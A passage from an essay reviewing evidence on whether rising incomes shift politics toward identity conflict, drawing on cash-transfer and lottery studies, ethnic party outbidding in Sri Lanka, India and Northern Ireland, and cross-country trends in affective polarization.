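Religion and strength of opinion mattered more than income. The most religious respondents gave each social issue about 3 points more than the least religious did. People with the most extreme opinions on a social issue gave it about 7 points more than people in the middle did.

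Health care received 15.4 points on average, more than any other issue. If abundance made good care free for everyone, voters might stop considering it when choosing a candidate, and some of those points would probably go to social issues. That could change voters' priorities more than a higher income would.

The survey also cannot separate the effect of absolute income from the effect of rank, because it was taken in one country at one time. Someone with $150,000 a year has more money than most people and also ranks above them. Enke and his co-authors assume that absolute income matters, not rank. If they are right, growth that reaches everyone will make values matter more in how people vote. But perhaps people vote on values because they feel secure in their place above others, in which case growth that lifts everyone equally will not have this effect.

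Election surveys also fit the model. Using data on about 3,200 voters in 2016, Enke and colleagues compared people with clearly liberal moral views to people with clearly conservative ones. Among the richest third, moral conservatives were 60 percentage points more likely than moral liberals to vote Republican, compared with 46 points among the poorest third. Rich moral liberals were also over 20 points more likely to vote Democratic than poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican. Well-off liberals thus vote against their economic interests more often than the conservative working class, the group that popular accounts of such voting usually feature.

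All of this evidence is correlational. For example, a childhood in a professional family might lead both to a high income and to a habit of thinking about politics in moral terms. The model also describes only how voters sort into parties, not how they feel about the other side. Voters could sort by values without becoming hostile to each other.

### A thousand dollars a month

To learn whether money itself changes people's politics, researchers need to give it to some people and not to others. OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory, did so from 2020 to 2023. Its founder is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI (The 19th, 2024). *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes et al., 2024) describes the political results.

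The trial gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month, tax-free, for three years. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month, mainly to keep them answering surveys. Participants lived in Illinois and Texas, were between 21 and 40 when they joined, and had household incomes of no more than three times the federal poverty level. Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the research, told the broadcaster Chris Hayes that the average household income was just under $30,000. The payments therefore raised it by roughly 40 percent. Participants knew the money did not come from the government, so gratitude for a public benefit could not explain any change in their politics.

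The researchers listed their political questions in advance in a plan titled *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*. They asked for people's views on same-sex marriage, abortion, immigration and the acceptance of transgender people, and whether it would be good to have army rule or a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with Congress and elections. To measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other, they had participants rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Participants rated racial groups and immigrants on the same scale.

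The money had almost no effect on recipients' politics. They were no more likely to vote and no better informed about politics than the control group, and their views on policy largely stayed the same. Broockman and colleagues also found no change in polarization, trust in government or support for democracy.

The finding of no effect is informative because the estimates were fairly precise. For turnout, the 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects consistent with the data, excluded an effect as large as the usual gap between richer and poorer Americans. The interval for economic views also excluded an effect large enough to explain why richer people tend to be more conservative on economic questions. Much of these differences must therefore come from something other than current income, such as upbringing or education.

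A few of the recipients' feelings did become warmer. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that recipients rated their own racial group and other racial groups about 2 points higher on the 100-point scale. They also thought better of their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the payments. David Broockman told Hayes that recipients felt 1 to 3 points warmer toward nearly every group the researchers asked about, including the opposing party. He and his co-authors suspect that having more money puts people in a better mood, which makes them a little kinder to everyone. These changes are tiny, but they are the opposite of what the claim about abundance predicts.

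There was also some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, though on average they worked slightly less. They became somewhat less likely to agree that people should not have to work if they don't want to. Broockman suggested that recipients may have wanted to show they were not the kind of people who would misuse the money, or that they may have credited their own effort for what the money helped them do, especially if they found a job during the trial. Either way, the finding fits Fukuyama's view that an income does not replace the standing people get from work.

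The trial is a limited test of the second step, which concerns how much weight voters give each issue, because the researchers planned to ask only which side people take. A recipient could have started basing their vote on abortion instead of the minimum wage without changing any answers.

Such a change might have led some recipients to switch parties, but their party loyalties stayed the same. However, the luxury-goods survey implies that the effect would have been too small to detect. A 40 percent rise in income goes with only about 0.6 extra points, out of 100, for all five social issues together. Few voters are so evenly torn between economics and values that this would change their party. The result is therefore consistent with Enke's model, but it is evidence against the view that a moderate rise in income makes people hostile within a few years.

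Broockman himself thinks the broader theory is right. He told Hayes that Americans have put less weight on economic issues as the country has grown richer. He thought recipients might have become slightly more liberal on social issues, but only "if you squint".

The finding on democracy needs particular caution because nearly everyone in America endorses democracy when asked. Such answers often fail to predict what people do, according to the communication scholar Erik Nisbet (Northwestern University, 2026). Nisbet and Chloe Mortenson instead ran an experiment to see how more than 600 US residents would trade democratic principles against economic security. Support for the principles fell substantially when economic hardship was at stake. This supports the rival view that insecurity endangers democracy, but the experiment doesn't show what comfortable people would do if they thought their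 religion or nation was at stake.

### Lottery winners in three countries

Lotteries pay larger sums than any research budget could, and the winners are random among people who hold the same tickets. Researchers have used them to study politics in the United States, Britain and Sweden.

In the United States, Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) surveyed about 340 lottery winners. The winners were more hostile to estate taxes than similar people who had not won, but their other political views were much the same. Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, caution that the winners who agreed to take part in that survey may be unusual. Peterson (2016) found that American winners were more likely to side with the Republicans, but only if they had not previously registered with a party.

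Powdthavee and Oswald followed the same people over time using a large British household survey that asked its members each year about their politics and lottery wins. They placed each person on a seven-point scale from very strong support for Labour to very strong support for the Conservatives. They focused particularly on 541 wins of more than £500. The largest was £200,000, according to *Money makes people right-wing and inegalitarian* (Dunn, 2014), a press summary of the study.

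Lottery winners tended to move toward the Conservatives, and the larger the win, the further they moved. They also became more likely to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. The effect was stronger among men. The survey did not record how many tickets each person had bought, so Powdthavee and Oswald could not tell losing players from people who had never played. They therefore compared people in a year when they won a lot with the same people in a year when they won a little.

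The Swedish evidence is the strongest. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) used records of four lotteries with more than 400,000 players, who had won a total of about $1 billion. It compared winners of large prizes with people who had the same chance of winning but won less or nothing. It measured political views with a 2016 survey of 3,362 people who had entered the lottery data between 5 and 22 years earlier. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries, so respondents had no reason to connect their answers with their winnings.

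Winning had its clearest effect on opinions about taxes that winners would have to pay. Sweden had abolished its taxes on wealth and inheritance and changed its tax on homes in the 2000s, and politicians still argued about bringing them back. Each $100,000 won increased opposition to such taxes by 0.044 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval about 0.013 to 0.075). This is a small change, since a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually spread around the average. It is also understandable, because under the old wealth tax a $100,000 prize could have cost its winner up to $803 a year.

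The estimated effect of $100,000 on moral values was 0.005 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.024 to 0.034. Even at the upper end, a $500,000 prize would shift a person's moral values by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Respondents were asked which kinds of behaviour they could justify, which is only part of what identity conflict is about. But Brännlund and colleagues also found no effect on attitudes to immigration, and large prizes did not make people more likely to vote. They found some signs of a shift toward right-wing parties, but these were too weak to be sure of.

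All three countries therefore offer some evidence that extra money moves people to the right on economic matters, but none that it makes them care more about nation or religion. We may learn little about abundance from this shift, because someone who wins £200,000 becomes richer relative to other people and so has more to lose from redistribution. If everyone won £200,000, that reason for voting Conservative would disappear. Lottery studies, like the survey of 100 points, don't separate the effect of having more money from the effect of having more than one's neighbours.

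Like the American trial, the Swedish survey recorded people's positions but not how much each issue counted in their vote. So none of these studies of cash gifts has directly tested whether extra money changes how much each issue counts. A future trial could do so at little extra cost by adding the 100-point question.

### What individual gifts may miss

The cash trial paid recipients $1,000 a month for three years, and they knew from the start when it would end. Temporary payments like these can cover a car repair, but they cannot remove worries about old age. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the money brought large improvements in stress and food security, but these soon faded. Recipients spent most of the money, and a summary on co-author Sarah Miller's *New Research* page concludes that large temporary payments may not improve the long-term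 finances of young, low-income households. Participants were still living with scarcity, and when interviewers asked which policies would help them most, they ranked cheaper health care, education and housing above cash.

Hayes suggested to Broockman that payments might have large effects only above some threshold. He compared poverty to a roof with three leaks, where repairing one still leaves buckets on the floor, and suggested that $5,000 a month might transform people's lives in a way that $1,000 did not. Broockman doubted it, noting that people quickly get used to a new standard of living and respond more to changes than to levels. He expected that if everyone became that much richer, they would complain about different things. Neither man had evidence from payments of that size to American families.

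One Swedish lottery paid winners between $1,400 and $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years, which is close to a private guaranteed income. Winners of large lump sums also tended to spend them over decades. Short-lived payments are therefore a less likely explanation for why winning had no effect on moral values or immigration views. But most Swedes could already count on public health care and pensions, so a prize may have added more luxury than security.

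A second difficulty is that the American recipients were all adults. If Inglehart is right that people form their basic values before adulthood, the money came too late to change them. Payments from a casino on a Native American reservation offer a partial test because they reached whole families for years. *Show Them the Money*, by Holbein, Akee and colleagues, found that payments of about $4,000 a year did not make parents more likely to vote. But children from poorer families who grew up with the money voted more often as adults, as *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* also reports. That fits Inglehart's expectation of a delay, although the study measured whether people voted, not which issues they voted on. In Sweden, parents' lottery wins had no such effect on their children, perhaps because few of those children were poor.

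People also react to where money comes from. Broockman described research by Brian Hamel on two public works programmes of the 1930s. One hired workers directly, so they knew the government was paying them, and it increased support for the Democrats who had created it. The other paid private firms to hire workers and had no effect on votes. A government that sent everyone a share of the wealth from AI would be a very visible source of income. Voters might fight about the size of the payment and who deserves it, which would keep money at the centre of politics.

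The largest gap in this evidence is that giving money to scattered individuals leaves the rest of society unchanged. The trial's planners acknowledged that they could not study how a universal payment would affect the wider culture, including attitudes to work, and that a trial covering whole communities would probably cost billions of dollars. Spain's Christmas lottery comes a little closer to a universal payment, because winning tickets cluster geographically and can bring a province prizes worth up to 3 percent of its economic output. These winnings made local voters more content with their government, at least for a while. Brännlund and colleagues cite a study by Bagues and Esteve-Volart (2016), which found that voters in winning provinces became more likely to support the party in power.

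Even a Spanish province is too small to change national parties' positions, and the main luxury-goods model also treats those positions as fixed. An earlier version of the model, *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization* (Enke, Polborn and Wu, 2022), lets each party adopt policies that reflect its supporters' preferences. In that version, the parties move further apart on social issues as rising incomes sort voters by values.

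This could turn a small change in voters into a large one. Suppose the poor conservative woman still has a w of 0.4, but enough other people have changed sides to move the parties further apart, and the value of the right party's social policy to her rises from 1 unit of P to 2. Values then count for 0.8 and economics for 0.6, so she votes right even though her own income hasn't changed. No study of individual windfalls could detect this effect, because it depends on how parties respond when many voters change at once.

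## Party outbidding in Sri Lanka, India and Northern Ireland

In the third step, parties harden their demands. This resembles what political scientists call outbidding, where parties of the same group win votes by making ever more extreme demands on its behalf. The best-known example is Ceylon (renamed Sri Lanka in 1972).

### How Ceylon chose one language

When Ceylon became independent in 1948, about 70 percent of its people were Sinhalese, most of them Buddhists. Another 11 percent were Ceylon Tamils, whose ancestors had lived there for centuries, and 12 percent were Indian Tamils, whose families had come more recently to work on the tea estates. Under British rule, a government career had required English, and mission schools had taught more of it in the Tamil north. As a result, Tamils held about 30 percent of public service posts.

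Rabushka and Shepsle (1972), in *Politics in Plural Societies*, describe how a campaign against the English-speaking elite became a campaign against Tamils. The original campaign's slogan was *swabhasha*, or "own language". Sinhalese voters could take this to mean Sinhala, while Tamils could take it to mean both Sinhala and Tamil. All the major parties endorsed the slogan, and language did not dominate the 1952 election.

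The governing United National Party (UNP) wanted to replace English gradually. S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike, who wanted to replace it immediately, had left the government in 1951 and founded the Sri Lanka Freedom Party (SLFP). In 1954 the UNP prime minister, John Kotelawala, infuriated many Sinhalese by promising a Tamil audience that Sinhala and Tamil would have equal status. By the end of 1955 the SLFP was demanding that Sinhala be the only official language. The UNP adopted the same policy in February 1956, two months before an election.

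Since the parties now agreed on the policy, they competed over how quickly they would carry it out and whether voters could trust them to do it. Bandaranaike promised to make Sinhala the official language within forty-eight hours of taking office, while the UNP said it would need two to three years. He also argued that the UNP did not keep its promises, and its late switch to the policy made this easy to believe. His coalition won 51 of the 95 elected seats and the UNP kept only 8. The electoral system exaggerated the coalition's lead, which was about 40 percent of the vote to the UNP's 28 percent.

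Many Sinhalese saw the issue as one of survival. They were the majority in Ceylon but thought of themselves as a minority in danger, because only five or six million people in the world spoke Sinhala, all of them on the island, while forty to fifty million spoke Tamil, most of them across a narrow strait in India.

Parliament passed the Official Language Act in June 1956. Bandaranaike had planned to allow some official use of Tamil, but hard-liners in his coalition made him drop the idea, and riots followed. In 1957 he agreed with the main Tamil party, the Federal Party, that officials could use Tamil in the north and east. The UNP, the rival Sinhalese party, had just lost an election for being too moderate, but it now took the harder line and organised a protest march against the agreement. Bandaranaike abandoned it in April 1958 after Buddhist monks gathered at his house, and riots the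 next month killed hundreds of people. He then passed a law that allowed limited use of Tamil, but no government issued the rules needed to apply it until 1966. A Buddhist monk shot and killed him in September 1959. Rabushka and Shepsle think he probably died because of this compromise, though the senior monk behind the plot also had a grudge over business contracts.

*From Ethnic Outbidding to Ethnic Conflict* (DeVotta 2005) traces the later civil war to the effect of this competition on the state. As each party tried to outdo the other, public institutions became less impartial, and Tamils lost confidence in them. University admissions are an example. In the 1970s, governments first set different minimum marks for students who took the entrance examination in Sinhala and in Tamil, and then gave each district a quota of places (Sinmazdemir 2009, *Positive Discrimination, Negative Consequences?*).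 The number of Tamils entering university fell. War between the state and Tamil separatists began in 1983 and lasted until 2009, killing perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 people. Tamil became an official language in 1987, which showed that the two languages could have shared that status all along, but by then the separatists were fighting for their own state.

Sri Lanka supports the third step well but the fourth only in part. The country still held elections, and governments still lost them, so the majority kept most of its democratic rights. Minorities suffered most of the damage, some of it before the competition over language began. Laws passed in 1948 and 1949 denied citizenship to most Indian Tamils, who had won seven seats in 1947 but none in 1952.

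### Why the extreme promise wins

Rabushka and Shepsle built a general model of this kind of competition. They assume that politics in a divided country is about a single ethnic issue, that everyone within a community wants the same outcome, that the two communities want opposite outcomes, and that everyone sees the options in the same way. They also assume intense preferences, meaning that a voter would rather gamble between total victory and total defeat than accept a sure compromise.

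For example, a country has 100 voters, 60 in community A and 40 in community B, who value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Value to a voter in A | Value to a voter in B |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's language is official | 100 | 0 |
| Both languages are official | 30 | 30 |
| Only B's language is official | 0 | 100 |

These preferences are intense because every voter values an even chance of victory or defeat at 50 and a sure compromise at only 30.

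Before independence, leaders of both communities form a party together to end colonial rule. Each voter values a promise of two official languages at 30, but values a vague position at 50 if voters think either language might win, so the party does better by staying vague. Vagueness works even better if, as with *swabhasha*, each community thinks the slogan refers to its own language.

After independence, ambitious politicians whom this party has left out look for an issue of their own, and one promises to make A's language the only official one. A's voters value that outcome at 100, so the new party wins by 60 votes to 40. The old party can hint that it too will probably choose A's language, but A's voters value a 90 percent chance of getting it at only 90, and the hint reduces the party's value to B's voters from 50 to 10. If the old party makes the same promise outright, the rivals can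 compete only over which would act sooner and which is more sincere, as they did in Ceylon in 1956. B's voters turn to a party of their own, which can never win. Rabushka and Shepsle expect the majority to start changing the rules to favour itself and the minority to turn to protest or violence.

The extreme promise would win even if preferences were less intense. If a compromise were worth 70 instead of 30, voters would prefer it to the gamble, and an honest moderate party would beat a vague one. But A's voters would still prefer 100 to 70, so the extreme promise would win by 60 to 40. It wins because 60 people agree with one another and care about no other issue. If 11 of them preferred two official languages, the compromise would win by 51 to 49.

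In *The Theory of Political Ambiguity* (1976), Benjamin Page also doubted that a taste for gambling explains why politicians are vague. He argued that it could explain only some kinds of vagueness, and that candidates may prefer to spend their limited time on subjects that don't divide their supporters.

Mauritius, one of Rabushka and Shepsle's examples, has turned out better than they expected. The Indian Ocean island became independent in 1968 amid ethnic violence. People of Indian descent made up 67 percent of the population, and one party represented most of them. Yet Mauritius has become fairly rich, and its governments have repeatedly lost elections and left office. Its Indian majority was never as united as the model requires. It consisted of Hindus (51 percent of the population) and Muslims (16 percent), and the Hindus were divided by caste and ancestral language.

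### India's many majorities

Kanchan Chandra (2005), in *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability*, used India to argue that outbidding can give way to moderation when voters have several identities that parties can appeal to. About 80 percent of Indians are Hindus, so if religion were the only issue, a party that promised to put Hindus first would be unbeatable. But each Hindu also belongs to a caste and speaks one of many languages. Indian institutions make these identities matter in politics too, because governments reserve jobs and university places for lower castes and most state borders follow language. A Hindu party therefore competes for some of its voters with parties that appeal to lower castes or to speakers of a regional language. To win a majority, it needs people who put caste or language before religion, and it can attract them by moderating its demands.

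In the 1990s, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's main Hindu nationalist party, behaved much as Chandra's theory predicts. In December 1992 a Hindu crowd destroyed a mosque in the town of Ayodhya, where the BJP wanted to build a temple on the same site. A year later, an alliance of two parties based largely on lower castes kept the BJP from returning to power in Uttar Pradesh, the state that includes Ayodhya. In 1996 the BJP became the largest party in the national parliament, but its government fell after thirteen days because too few other parties would support it. In 1998 it left its three most divisive demands out of its programme for government: the temple, an end to the special status of Kashmir (India's only state with a Muslim majority), and a single code of family law for all religions. It then formed a coalition that governed until 2004, with one early election during that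 time.

India also avoided Ceylon's mistake over language. Under the constitution, Hindi was to replace English as the national government's main official language in 1965, but the government agreed to keep English after riots in the Tamil-speaking south. Hindi speakers were well under half the population, so a party that championed Hindi alone could not expect to win a national majority.

Later events weaken Chandra's case. The BJP won a parliamentary majority on its own in 2014 and again in 2019, partly by persuading many lower-caste Hindus to vote for it. With that majority, it ended Kashmir's special status in 2019, and in January 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi led the opening of the temple at Ayodhya. But in that year's election the opposition campaigned on caste, warning that the BJP might weaken the system of reserved places. The BJP lost its majority, along with the constituency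 that includes Ayodhya. Voters' other identities, such as caste, can therefore restrain a majority, but only while parties keep appealing to them.

### Hard-liners who compromised

Northern Ireland is a better guide to rich countries because it is part of one. Protestants made up about two-thirds of its population when Rabushka and Shepsle wrote, and voting had followed religion since the partition of Ireland in 1920. Outbidding described its politics well at the time. Ian Paisley, a Protestant preacher, had built a following by attacking Protestant leaders who offered concessions to Catholics. In 1974 a strike by Protestant workers brought down a government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. About 3,500 people died in three decades of violence.

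The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 created a shared government. At first, moderate parties led both communities. Then voters turned to the hard-liners, Paisley's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) and Sinn Féin, which had long been the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Between 1998 and 2007, the DUP's share of the vote in elections to the regional assembly rose from 18 to 30 percent, and Sinn Féin's rose from 18 to 26 percent.

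In *Extremist Outbidding in Ethnic Party Systems Is Not Inevitable* (2009), Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary point out that Sinn Féin and the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) both became more moderate as they gained votes. The IRA gave up its weapons in 2005, and Sinn Féin agreed to support the police in January 2007. That May, the DUP's Ian Paisley and Martin McGuinness, a former IRA commander, became joint heads of Northern Ireland's government.

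Mitchell and his co-authors call these organisations "tribune" parties. Drawing on election surveys from 1998 and 2003, they argue that many people voted for these parties as the strongest representatives of their community and did not want the agreement to end. Someone going through a divorce may similarly hire the toughest lawyer to get a good settlement. In Rabushka and Shepsle's model, people who vote for a hard-line party want a hard-line outcome, but a voter in Northern Ireland could want a hard-line party to negotiate a compromise.

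The pressure to outbid continued. Some unionists who objected to sharing power with Sinn Féin founded a harder-line party, Traditional Unionist Voice, in 2007. It won nearly 8 percent of the vote in 2022, up from under 3 percent five years earlier. By then, the DUP had pulled out of the government over checks on goods arriving from Britain, and it stayed out for two years.

A tough negotiator is also most useful when there is something to divide. In 2017 the DUP obtained £1 billion of extra public money for Northern Ireland in return for supporting the government in London. In the same period, a dispute over legal recognition of the Irish language helped keep the regional government closed for three years. Abundance would make prizes such as extra public money less valuable, but it would not settle disputes like the one over language.

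### How often parties outbid each other

Outbidding is a well-known idea, but less is known about how common it is. Spáč and Zagrapan note in *Between Conflict and Cooperation* that few studies have tested how ethnic parties compete for votes, and that rivalry between parties of the same ethnic group does not always lead to outbidding.

The political scientist Christina Zuber looked for outbidding among the Hungarian and Bosniak minorities in Serbia, where conditions seemed to favour it. She studied party documents, media reports and 18 interviews with party leaders, and found that strategies varied even among parties of the same minority. She argues that this is because these parties compete both against rivals within their own group and in the wider party system. A Hungarian party that takes an extreme position may beat its Hungarian rivals but lose support or allies elsewhere.

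Zuber therefore expects outbidding only where the party system is fully segmented, meaning that voters choose only among parties of their own group. According to the University of Konstanz's *Ethnic parties and the EPAC expert survey*, the vast majority of ethnic minority parties also have to deal with non-ethnic ones. Zuber and her colleague Edina Szöcsik created that survey, in which experts rate parties' positions on ethnic questions. *Ethnic outbidding and nested competition* (Zuber and Szöcsik, 2015) examines why some minority parties in Europe are more extreme than others.

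One reason may be economic. In *Turning discontent into votes*, McGauvran and Stewart (2021) used the survey to follow 124 parties in 22 European countries between 2011 and 2017. Most parties became more extreme where income gaps between ethnic groups had widened, and most became more moderate where the gaps had narrowed. They also studied more than 600 mayoral candidates in Romania and Slovakia, mostly from parties of the Hungarian minority. Candidates of the more extreme parties did better when inequality between groups was higher.

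This finding gives some support to the view that abundance will calm politics, provided that it closes the gaps between groups. But the study covers only a few years and cannot show that inequality caused the change. Many of these parties also represent minorities too small to win a national majority by themselves, whereas the danger in Ceylon came from parties that could win one.

### What abundance could take away

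Income gaps within groups may have the opposite effect, because they give people a reason to cooperate with members of other groups. Class is called a cross-cutting division when it puts members of the same identity group on different sides. A poor Sinhalese farmer and a poor Tamil farmer disagree about language but may both want cheaper food and higher taxes on landowners.

Suppose that in the earlier example, 35 of the 60 voters in A are poor and 25 are rich, while 25 of the 40 in B are poor and 15 are rich. A new party of the poor promises to make both languages official and to redistribute income from the rich, which is worth 80 to each poor voter. A poor voter in A values this programme at 110 (30 for the language policy and 80 for the money), compared with 100 for the party that promises only A's language. Poor voters in B also value it at 110. The party of the poor wins 60 votes, and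 the country has two official languages. The party of A can't easily copy its economic policy, because it would risk losing its 25 rich supporters.

Then machines make everyone comfortable, and redistribution is worth only 10 to the people who used to be poor. The 35 of them who belong to A now value the cross-community party at 40 and the party of A at 100. They switch, and the party of A wins 60 votes to 40. Nobody has become less tolerant or changed their opinion about language, but the formerly poor voters of A no longer need those of B. In this example, the alliance breaks up once the value of redistribution falls below 70.

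Ceylon offers some support for this reasoning. Economic trouble helped the moderate UNP win in 1965. Bandaranaike's widow, Sirimavo, had led the government since 1960, and Rabushka and Shepsle attribute her defeat to economic stagnation, corruption and her increasingly dictatorial rule. These complaints pushed language into the background. The UNP formed a government with Tamil support and appointed the first Tamil cabinet minister since 1956. In opposition, Sirimavo Bandaranaike returned to ethnic themes. The UNP ran in 1970 on its record of steady economic progress and won only 17 seats to her party's 90. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the UNP had also halved the subsidised rice ration, which she promised to restore.

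India's caste politics may be vulnerable in the same way. Lower-caste parties compete with Hindu nationalists partly by defending reserved government jobs and university places. If nobody needed a government job, voters would have one less reason to vote by caste instead of religion. Caste would still matter for marriage and respect, so the division might weaken but not disappear.

### When groups trade with each other

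Sinmazdemir studies another way a dispute over income can bring ethnic groups together. His model has three groups, none a majority: the rich, a poor ethnic minority, and poor people outside that minority. The minority wants redistribution and a preferential policy, such as reserved university places. The other poor want only redistribution, and the rich want neither.

If the groups cannot form alliances, the result is full redistribution and no preferential policy. But the rich can offer the minority its policy in exchange for lower taxes on the rich, which gives two groups with opposite economic interests a reason to cooperate.

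The deal is worthwhile for the rich only if full redistribution would cost them more than the policy does. If everyone had the same income, redistribution would cost nobody anything, so the minority would have nothing to offer. If average income grew but relative gaps stayed the same, the rich would have more to lose from full redistribution and more reason to make the deal. The deal might still disappear in an unequal society if people became so comfortable that they no longer cared much about taxes.

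Sinmazdemir also asks when a group would try to overthrow democracy to get its way, but in this part of his model abundance makes conflict less likely. A minority that has not won its preferred policy compares what it could gain from a rebellion with what it could lose. For example, a rebellion might have a one-in-three chance of winning a policy worth $6,000 a year to each member, an expected gain of $2,000, while the fighting and its possible results would cost each member an average of 10 percent of their income. Rebellion would then seem worth the risk to members with $10,000 a year, whose expected loss is $1,000, but not to members with $40,000, whose expected loss is $4,000.

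This result holds only if the policy is worth the same amount of money to rich and poor people. If it is worth 60 percent of a person's income, the expected gain is 20 percent of income and the expected loss is 10 percent, so rebellion looks attractive at every income level. A reserved university place may be closer to the first case, and official status for one's language closer to the second. In the model, growth can also make a society less stable by giving the rich a reason to rebel when redistribution is high and pre-tax incomes are very unequal. Sinmazdemir called the paper a very preliminary draft and left testing its predictions for later.

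### When the poor vote by ethnicity

Huber (2014), in *Ethnicity or class?*, explains ethnic voting with a model in which voters care only about money, not ethnicity. The winning party divides government revenue among the members of the group it represents, either an ethnic community or an income class, so voters want to belong to the smallest group that can still win.

If the government has $6,000 to divide in a country of 100 voters, a party for the 60 members of ethnic group A can offer them $100 each. If 75 voters are poor, a party of the poor can offer only $80 each. Poor members of A belong to both groups and decide the election, and they choose the ethnic party because it offers them more. If only 52 voters are poor, the party of the poor can offer about $115 each, and they choose that party instead. In practice, the winning party only has to match the losing party's best offer, and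 its leaders keep the rest. Huber concludes that ethnic politics is more likely where the population is diverse and a very large share of it is poor.

In Huber's model, falling poverty encourages class politics, at least while the poor remain a majority. Abundance would remove the motive for both class and ethnic parties, since voters who want only money would have little left to fight over. The model therefore gives reason for optimism where ethnic voting is really a contest over public jobs and spending. Where people care about language or religion for its own sake, as in Rabushka and Shepsle's model, the conflict would remain even if politics were no longer about money.

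The source of the government's money also affects which party wins. Huber compares windfalls, such as oil revenue and foreign aid, with taxes on the work of the rich. A winning ethnic party gives money to both rich and poor members of its group, and the rich members then work less and pay less tax. If 65 voters are poor and the $6,000 is a windfall, the ethnic party can offer each of its voters $100 and the party of the poor about $92, so the ethnic party wins. But if the money comes from taxes and an ethnic victory would reduce it by a tenth, the ethnic party can offer only $90 and loses.

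A government funded by the output of machines would be closer to the first situation, because its revenue would barely depend on whether rich people worked. Huber's reasoning suggests that voters would have more reason to organise by ethnicity during a transition in which AI brings in large revenues but many people are still short of money.

### Poor countries as a guide to rich ones

Most examples of violent outbidding come from poor or newly independent states. Horowitz (2014) defines a severely divided society as one where identities that people are born into matter more in politics than class or other divisions, a few groups compete for control of the central government, and those groups have a history of hostility. He notes that such societies are common in Africa, the Caribbean, the Middle East, Asia, and the post-communist countries of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most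 rich democracies do not fit this definition.

Ceylon in 1956 differed from them in two other ways. A government job was one of the few routes into the middle class, so the choice of official language decided who could earn a good living. Abundance would remove that part of the dispute. The new state also had not settled basic questions such as who was a citizen and which languages officials would use. Most rich democracies settled these long ago, which gives outbidding parties fewer openings, although immigration can reopen the question of who belongs.

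Belgium is a rich country with a segmented party system. Between 1968 and 1978, its three main national parties each split into Dutch-speaking and French-speaking parties. Since then, most Belgians have chosen among parties of their own language group, and Zuber expects outbidding under that condition. After the 2010 election, the parties took 541 days to form a government. But almost nobody has died in the dispute between the language groups, and elections and courts have continued to work. Prosperity may be part of the reason, and so may a constitution that makes the two groups govern together. Ceylon had neither, so comparing it with Belgium cannot show how much each one mattered.

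## Partisan hostility in twelve rich democracies and its effect on democratic norms

Few rich democracies have parties that each represent one language community, as Belgium's do, but a party can itself become a group that people belong to and defend. *American Affective Polarization in Comparative Perspective* (Gidron, Adams and Horne, 2020) cites figures showing that about 5 percent of American party supporters in 1960 said a marriage across party lines would displease them, compared with about 50 percent in 2010. If abundance intensifies identity conflict, such hostility should have grown as rich countries got richer. If the fourth step is right, that hostility should also make people more willing to let their own leaders break democratic rules.

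### How researchers measure hostility

Researchers usually measure affective polarization as the American cash trial did, by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer". In the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?*, the political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen gives the example of someone who rates their own party 90 and the opposing party 10. Their score is 80, the difference between the two ratings.

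Because most democracies have more than two parties, *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) averages the gaps between a person's rating of their own party and their ratings of the others, giving more weight to parties with more supporters. Suppose a woman rates her own party 80 and two others 50 and 20, and the party she rates 50 has twice as many supporters as the one she rates 20. The gaps of 30 and 60 are weighted two-thirds and one-third, so her score is 40. A country's score is the average for everyone who identifies with a party, so it can rise when lukewarm supporters stop identifying with one, even if nobody becomes more hostile.

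### Twelve countries over four decades

Boxell and his co-authors combined 149 surveys from twelve OECD countries. The average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other one in 1978 and 56.3 points above it in 2020. A straight line fitted to the American surveys rises by 5.6 points a decade, the steepest slope of the twelve. Hostility rose more slowly in five of the other countries and fell in six.

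The table gives the trend in each country, in points per decade.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Switzerland | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| France | 2.6 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Denmark | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Canada | 1.5 | −0.1 | 4.7 |
| New Zealand | 1.4 | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | 6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | 0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
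| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

All twelve countries grew much richer over this period, so growth alone cannot explain why hostility doubled in the United States and fell in Germany. Hostility also moved in opposite directions in Switzerland and Norway, two of the richest countries in the world.

Many of these estimates are imprecise. The Swiss trend comes from only six surveys. Over the whole period, the rise is statistically significant only in the United States and Denmark, and the fall only in Sweden and Germany. Question wording also varied across surveys. When Boxell and colleagues counted only the two largest parties in each country, Canada's trend became negative and Japan's became strongly positive.

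The figures since 2000 fit the claim about abundance better, because hostility rose in ten of the twelve countries. The rise could be a delayed effect of prosperity, which Inglehart expected to take a generation to change politics. But most of these economies grew more slowly after 2000 than before, so the timing is at least as consistent with Benjamin Friedman's theory that people become less generous when their incomes stop rising. The figures can't show which explanation is right, because only the American rise, of the ten, is statistically clear.

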